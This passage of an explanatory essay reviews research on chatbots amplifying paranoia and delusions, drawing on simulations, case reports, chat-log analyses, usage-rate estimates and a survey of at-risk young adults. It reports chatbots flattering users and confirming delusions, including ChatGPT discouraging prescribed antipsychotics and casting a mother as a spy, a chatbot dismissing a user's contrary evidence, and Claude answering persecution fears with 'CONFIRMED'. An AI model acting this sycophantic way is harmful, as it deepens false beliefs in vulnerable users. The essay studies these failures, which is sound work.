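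*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine chatbots respond to simulated users with signs of psychosis, mania (abnormally high energy and confidence), depression, insecure attachment or OCD. A language model played the users in 810 conversations, and another model scored the chatbots' replies for concerning behaviour. Scores were highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for OCD. They were also low when the simulated user mainly wanted reassurance.

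The study had no profile for ordinary anxiety, and OCD is only a rough substitute. The simulated users also had instructions to provoke unsafe replies, and a conversation could end as soon as they got one, so the scores don't show how often real users receive such replies. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Still, the gap between the psychosis and OCD results is a good reason not to apply findings about either condition to everyone who is afraid.

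### Two copies of one model discuss the lunch

Dohnány and colleagues tested belief amplification by simulating conversations between a chatbot and an employee with a set level of paranoia. Separate copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the two roles. Each conversation began with the employee saying that the team hadn't invited them to lunch and that it felt intentional, though they might be overthinking it. The chatbot had one of six personas, which ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking open questions. The researchers ran each of the 30 pairings of employee and chatbot ten times, for a total of 300 ten-turn conversations, and had a third copy of the model rate the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

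In the example pairing, both parties became more paranoid. Across all 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from the employee tended to precede a more paranoid reply from the chatbot (a coefficient of 0.45), and the reverse was also true (0.37). These figures adjust for the pairing, the stage of the conversation and each party's previous level of paranoia.

The coefficients show that the two parties moved together, but not that paranoia always grew. A calm reply followed by a calmer employee would produce the same kind of link. This matters for design because, if influence runs both ways, a chatbot could also calm a frightened user.

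The simulation is also weak evidence about people. Language models tend to continue a text in the style it began in, and two copies of the same model may match each other's style especially quickly. The simulated employee was paranoid because the researchers told it to be. Unlike a real person, it couldn't lose sleep, ask a friend or close the chat. In the PRISM-X experiment, simulated users were a poor guide to how sycophancy develops between a chatbot and a real person.

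Some of the chatbot's paranoia also came from its instructions. The researchers chose the personas to imitate what a chatbot might become after long use by one person, but they didn't test whether a real chatbot would change in that way. They accept that the simulation can reveal little about human thinking, and present it as evidence that a chatbot may adapt to a user's paranoia in unhelpful ways.

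### The amplification spiral

Augustin and colleagues offer a more detailed hypothesis, which they call the "amplification spiral". It combines three things that chatbots do.

One is linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot mirrors the user's words and sentence structure. If our user writes that his team is "freezing him out", the chatbot may repeat the phrase, and his interpretation becomes the agreed description of what happened. Augustin and colleagues cite a study in which 16 language models adapted to the style of the dialogues they were completing. In another study, of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the model adapted mainly to the user's first message, while users gradually adapted to the model's style.

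The chatbot also produces new material from the user's own history and ideas, which Augustin and colleagues call hyperpersonalised content. They describe a news report of a man who asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. It reportedly found references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. When his mother got angry that he had switched off a shared printer, ChatGPT reportedly suggested she was behaving like someone "protecting a surveillance asset".

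The last part is sycophancy, which experiments have linked to more extreme and more certain opinions. It differs from the other two because a chatbot can copy someone's vocabulary or use his life story while telling him he is mistaken. In the printer case, the chatbot had to both agree and supply a reason to believe an angry mother was a spy.

Augustin and colleagues stress that nobody has yet demonstrated the mechanism they propose. There is some evidence for each of its three parts, but none that they combine to produce delusions, and it is unknown whether closer mirroring makes delusions more likely. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why only a minority of users are affected.

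Augustin and colleagues separate cases in which a chatbot worsens an existing illness from those in which a previously healthy person develops a new false belief. Overmentalising and jumping to conclusions are most relevant to people who are already ill. For healthy people, Augustin and colleagues think a better comparison is how people come to believe conspiracy theories or join cults, through social influence and a lack of dissenting voices. Heightened threat sensitivity may therefore help explain some cases and have little to do with others.

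### Cases from newspapers and hospitals

Morrin and colleagues reviewed 20 cases reported in the media in an earlier paper. The recurring themes were spiritual awakening, the belief that an AI is conscious, and romantic attachment to a chatbot. Fears of surveillance or control also appeared, but persecution was not the main pattern. Journalists tend to report the most dramatic cases and can't carry out a psychiatric assessment.

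In many of these cases, people began using the chatbot more before their beliefs became firmer. The chatbot may have strengthened the beliefs, but heavier use can also be a sign of a developing illness. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people may be looking for reassurance as the world begins to frighten them. This seems especially plausible for threat-sensitive people, who have more fears to ask about.

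Clinicians can learn more about a case than journalists can, though they face the same problem. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. He shared a transcript in which ChatGPT told him "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." ChatGPT discouraged him from taking his prescribed antipsychotic, although it also told him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

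The man had recently taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and had slept for about five hours in six nights. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause. His delusions were also mainly about his own importance, although he worried that he would be in danger if his message spread around the world. He recovered after the hospital restricted his use of ChatGPT, but he had also received medication, slept properly and stopped taking drugs.

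A case report by Pierre and colleagues, summarised by Augustin and colleagues, comes closer to a natural experiment. A patient with no earlier psychosis became delusional while using a chatbot, recovered, and relapsed after using it again. A relapse after renewed exposure to a suspected cause usually strengthens the evidence that it is the cause. But this patient had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, which could explain the relapse on its own.

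Augustin and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no reported case had established that using AI caused a delusion. A single case can hardly establish this because it has no control group.

### What 19 people's chat logs contain

Chat logs show what each side wrote and when. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group for such people, and journalists referred others. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. They left out logs with no sign of delusions, so the study can't show how often chatbot use leads to delusions, or how these 19 users differed from heavy users who came to no harm.

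A language model labelled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking, and 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as claiming that the user or the user's ideas had great importance. It probably applied these labels too often. When 280 randomly chosen messages were each checked for one label, the model applied the label to 49 of them, while a majority of human raters applied it to 25.

A feeling of being watched was a theme in only three of the 19 logs, while pseudoscientific discoveries and belief in a conscious AI were each themes in nine. The logs are therefore better evidence about flattery and grand ideas than about fear.

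In another log, a user who thought an AI was conscious and suffering showed the chatbot articles and friends' comments that suggested otherwise. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in "danger" for having discovered something that others wanted to suppress. The user had looked for contrary evidence, which is the opposite of confirmation bias. Their sense of threat seems to have grown out of the conversation, though we can't tell from the log whether they had always been quick to see danger.

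In Stanford's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’*, Jared Moore says that such replies can be destabilising for someone "who is primed for delusion". That may be right, but the researchers couldn't tell which participants had been primed, because they had no diagnoses and no measure of what participants were like before they used a chatbot.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same project to study who was influencing whom. They tried to predict from the preceding messages whether each message would endorse a delusion. A statistical model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved within about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker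 but lasted longer, halving after about four-fifths of a turn.

Each side's earlier messages had a more lasting effect on its own later ones, with a half-life of about two and a half turns. Over whole conversations, the chatbot's influence on its own later messages accumulated the most, and once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. Starting a new conversation might interrupt this, unless stored memory carries over the old one.

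Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a later message isn't the same as causing it. The labels make the two harder to separate, because human raters judged that about a third of the user messages labelled delusional were not. The chatbot's reply responds to what the user has just written, so it gives a second clue to the user's state of mind. It could therefore improve the prediction of the user's next message even if it had no influence on the user.

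### How often chatbots confirm a fear

Larger datasets give a better idea of how rare such conversations are. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They found severe "reality distortion potential", such as confirming a delusion or making up information, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

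One group of these conversations closely resembles the lunch example. Users described surveillance or persecution, and Claude treated technical glitches, coincidences and incidents at work as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "this is stalking". Users asked "am I crazy?" and built larger theories on each confirmation. Among all the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, the most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling. Claude also validated users' existing beliefs far more often than it invented false information. Both findings fit the idea that people bring a suspicion about somebody's motives and Claude agrees with it.

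The tools classified transcripts and couldn't measure what users believed afterwards. Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, but others may have adopted one without writing anything that showed it. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so a few people may account for many of these cases. Other companies' chatbots may also behave differently.

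The rate of worrying conversations rose with signs of vulnerability, such as a crisis or isolation. This may not show that vulnerable users are more susceptible, because the same model rated both the user's vulnerability and the chatbot's behaviour from the same transcript, and a long story about persecution could raise both ratings. The researchers also didn't measure threat sensitivity, and much of what they counted as vulnerability, such as bereavement or debt, has no particular connection with it.

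In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that meant about 560,000 people. The percentage is close to Sharma and colleagues' 0.076% only by coincidence, because OpenAI counted people who seemed unwell, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the chatbot might mislead someone.

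Shah and Morrin caution that OpenAI's figure rests on automated analysis, which may affect its validity. Even a small error rate matters when a condition is so rare. If the system wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 healthy users, they would make up about five-sevenths of everyone it flagged. The figure also includes people who would have been ill anyway. Many people in a vulnerable state seem to talk to ChatGPT, but we can't tell from this figure whether ChatGPT made any of them worse.

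### Young adults at risk of psychosis

To find out who has such conversations, researchers need to measure people's traits as well as what they type. In July 2025, Buck and Maheux surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. They used a screening questionnaire to divide the 846 who had used generative AI into groups at elevated and lower risk of psychosis. A high score suggests that someone should see a clinician, but it isn't a diagnosis. The table gives the share of each group that reported each habit or agreed with each statement.

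| Habit or statement | Elevated risk (241 people) | Lower risk (605 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Sees an AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Sees an AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| AI provides facts about how others are working to harm me | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| AI helps me learn how people are spying on me | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Someone is using AI to monitor me secretly | 13.7% | 4.6% |
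| AI tries to control my behaviour | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| AI is an attempt by powerful people to control the world | 30.7% | 14.7% |

People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried AI, but those who used it were more likely to use it often and to treat it as a confidant. They were also over five times as likely to say that it gave them facts about people trying to harm them, although 200 of the 241 did not agree with that statement.

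Buck and Maheux surveyed people only once, so the results can't show whether AI made anyone more suspicious. As with loneliness, the at-risk group's heavier use could explain some of the difference. Some overlap between the answers is also unavoidable, because a questionnaire that picks out people with paranoid thoughts will pick out people who have them about AI. Buck and Maheux also didn't see the conversations, so someone who agreed that AI provides facts about harm may have received a false confirmation or may have read a threat into a harmless reply.

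### Would a suspicious person believe a chatbot?

Threat sensitivity could instead make people harder to persuade. Someone who suspects his colleagues may also suspect the company that runs the chatbot, especially if the chatbot brings up something he said months ago. Morrin and colleagues argue that people give a chatbot's statements more weight the more reliable it seems. If that is right, people who distrust a chatbot should be less persuaded by it.

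The survey provides some support for this prediction, because people at elevated risk more often thought that AI was monitoring or controlling them. But they were also more likely to see it as a friend or therapist. Across the 16 statements about unusual experiences with AI, people who agreed with the distrustful ones also tended to agree that AI had revealed threats or secrets to them. Some people may simply agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Still, the answers provide little evidence that suspicion of AI stops people from relying on it.

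Their distrust may also depend on whether the chatbot agrees with them, since people tend to see chatbots that share their views as unbiased and those that don't as biased. Our user might therefore trust a reply that confirms his fear and dismiss a reassuring one as an attempt to fool him.

Suppose he is 50 points sure, on a scale from 0 to 100, that his team left him out deliberately. His new belief depends on how much weight he gives the reply:

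new belief = old belief + weight × (chatbot's position − old belief)

If a threat-sensitive person's estimate of a danger starts at 50 and he gives a chatbot's estimate of 90 a weight of 0.5, he moves up to 70. If the chatbot's estimate is 10 and he gives it a weight of 0.2, he moves down to 42. Alarming replies therefore move him more than reassuring ones. He would appear resistant to persuasion in an experiment that tested only reassuring replies, but susceptible in one that tested only alarming replies.
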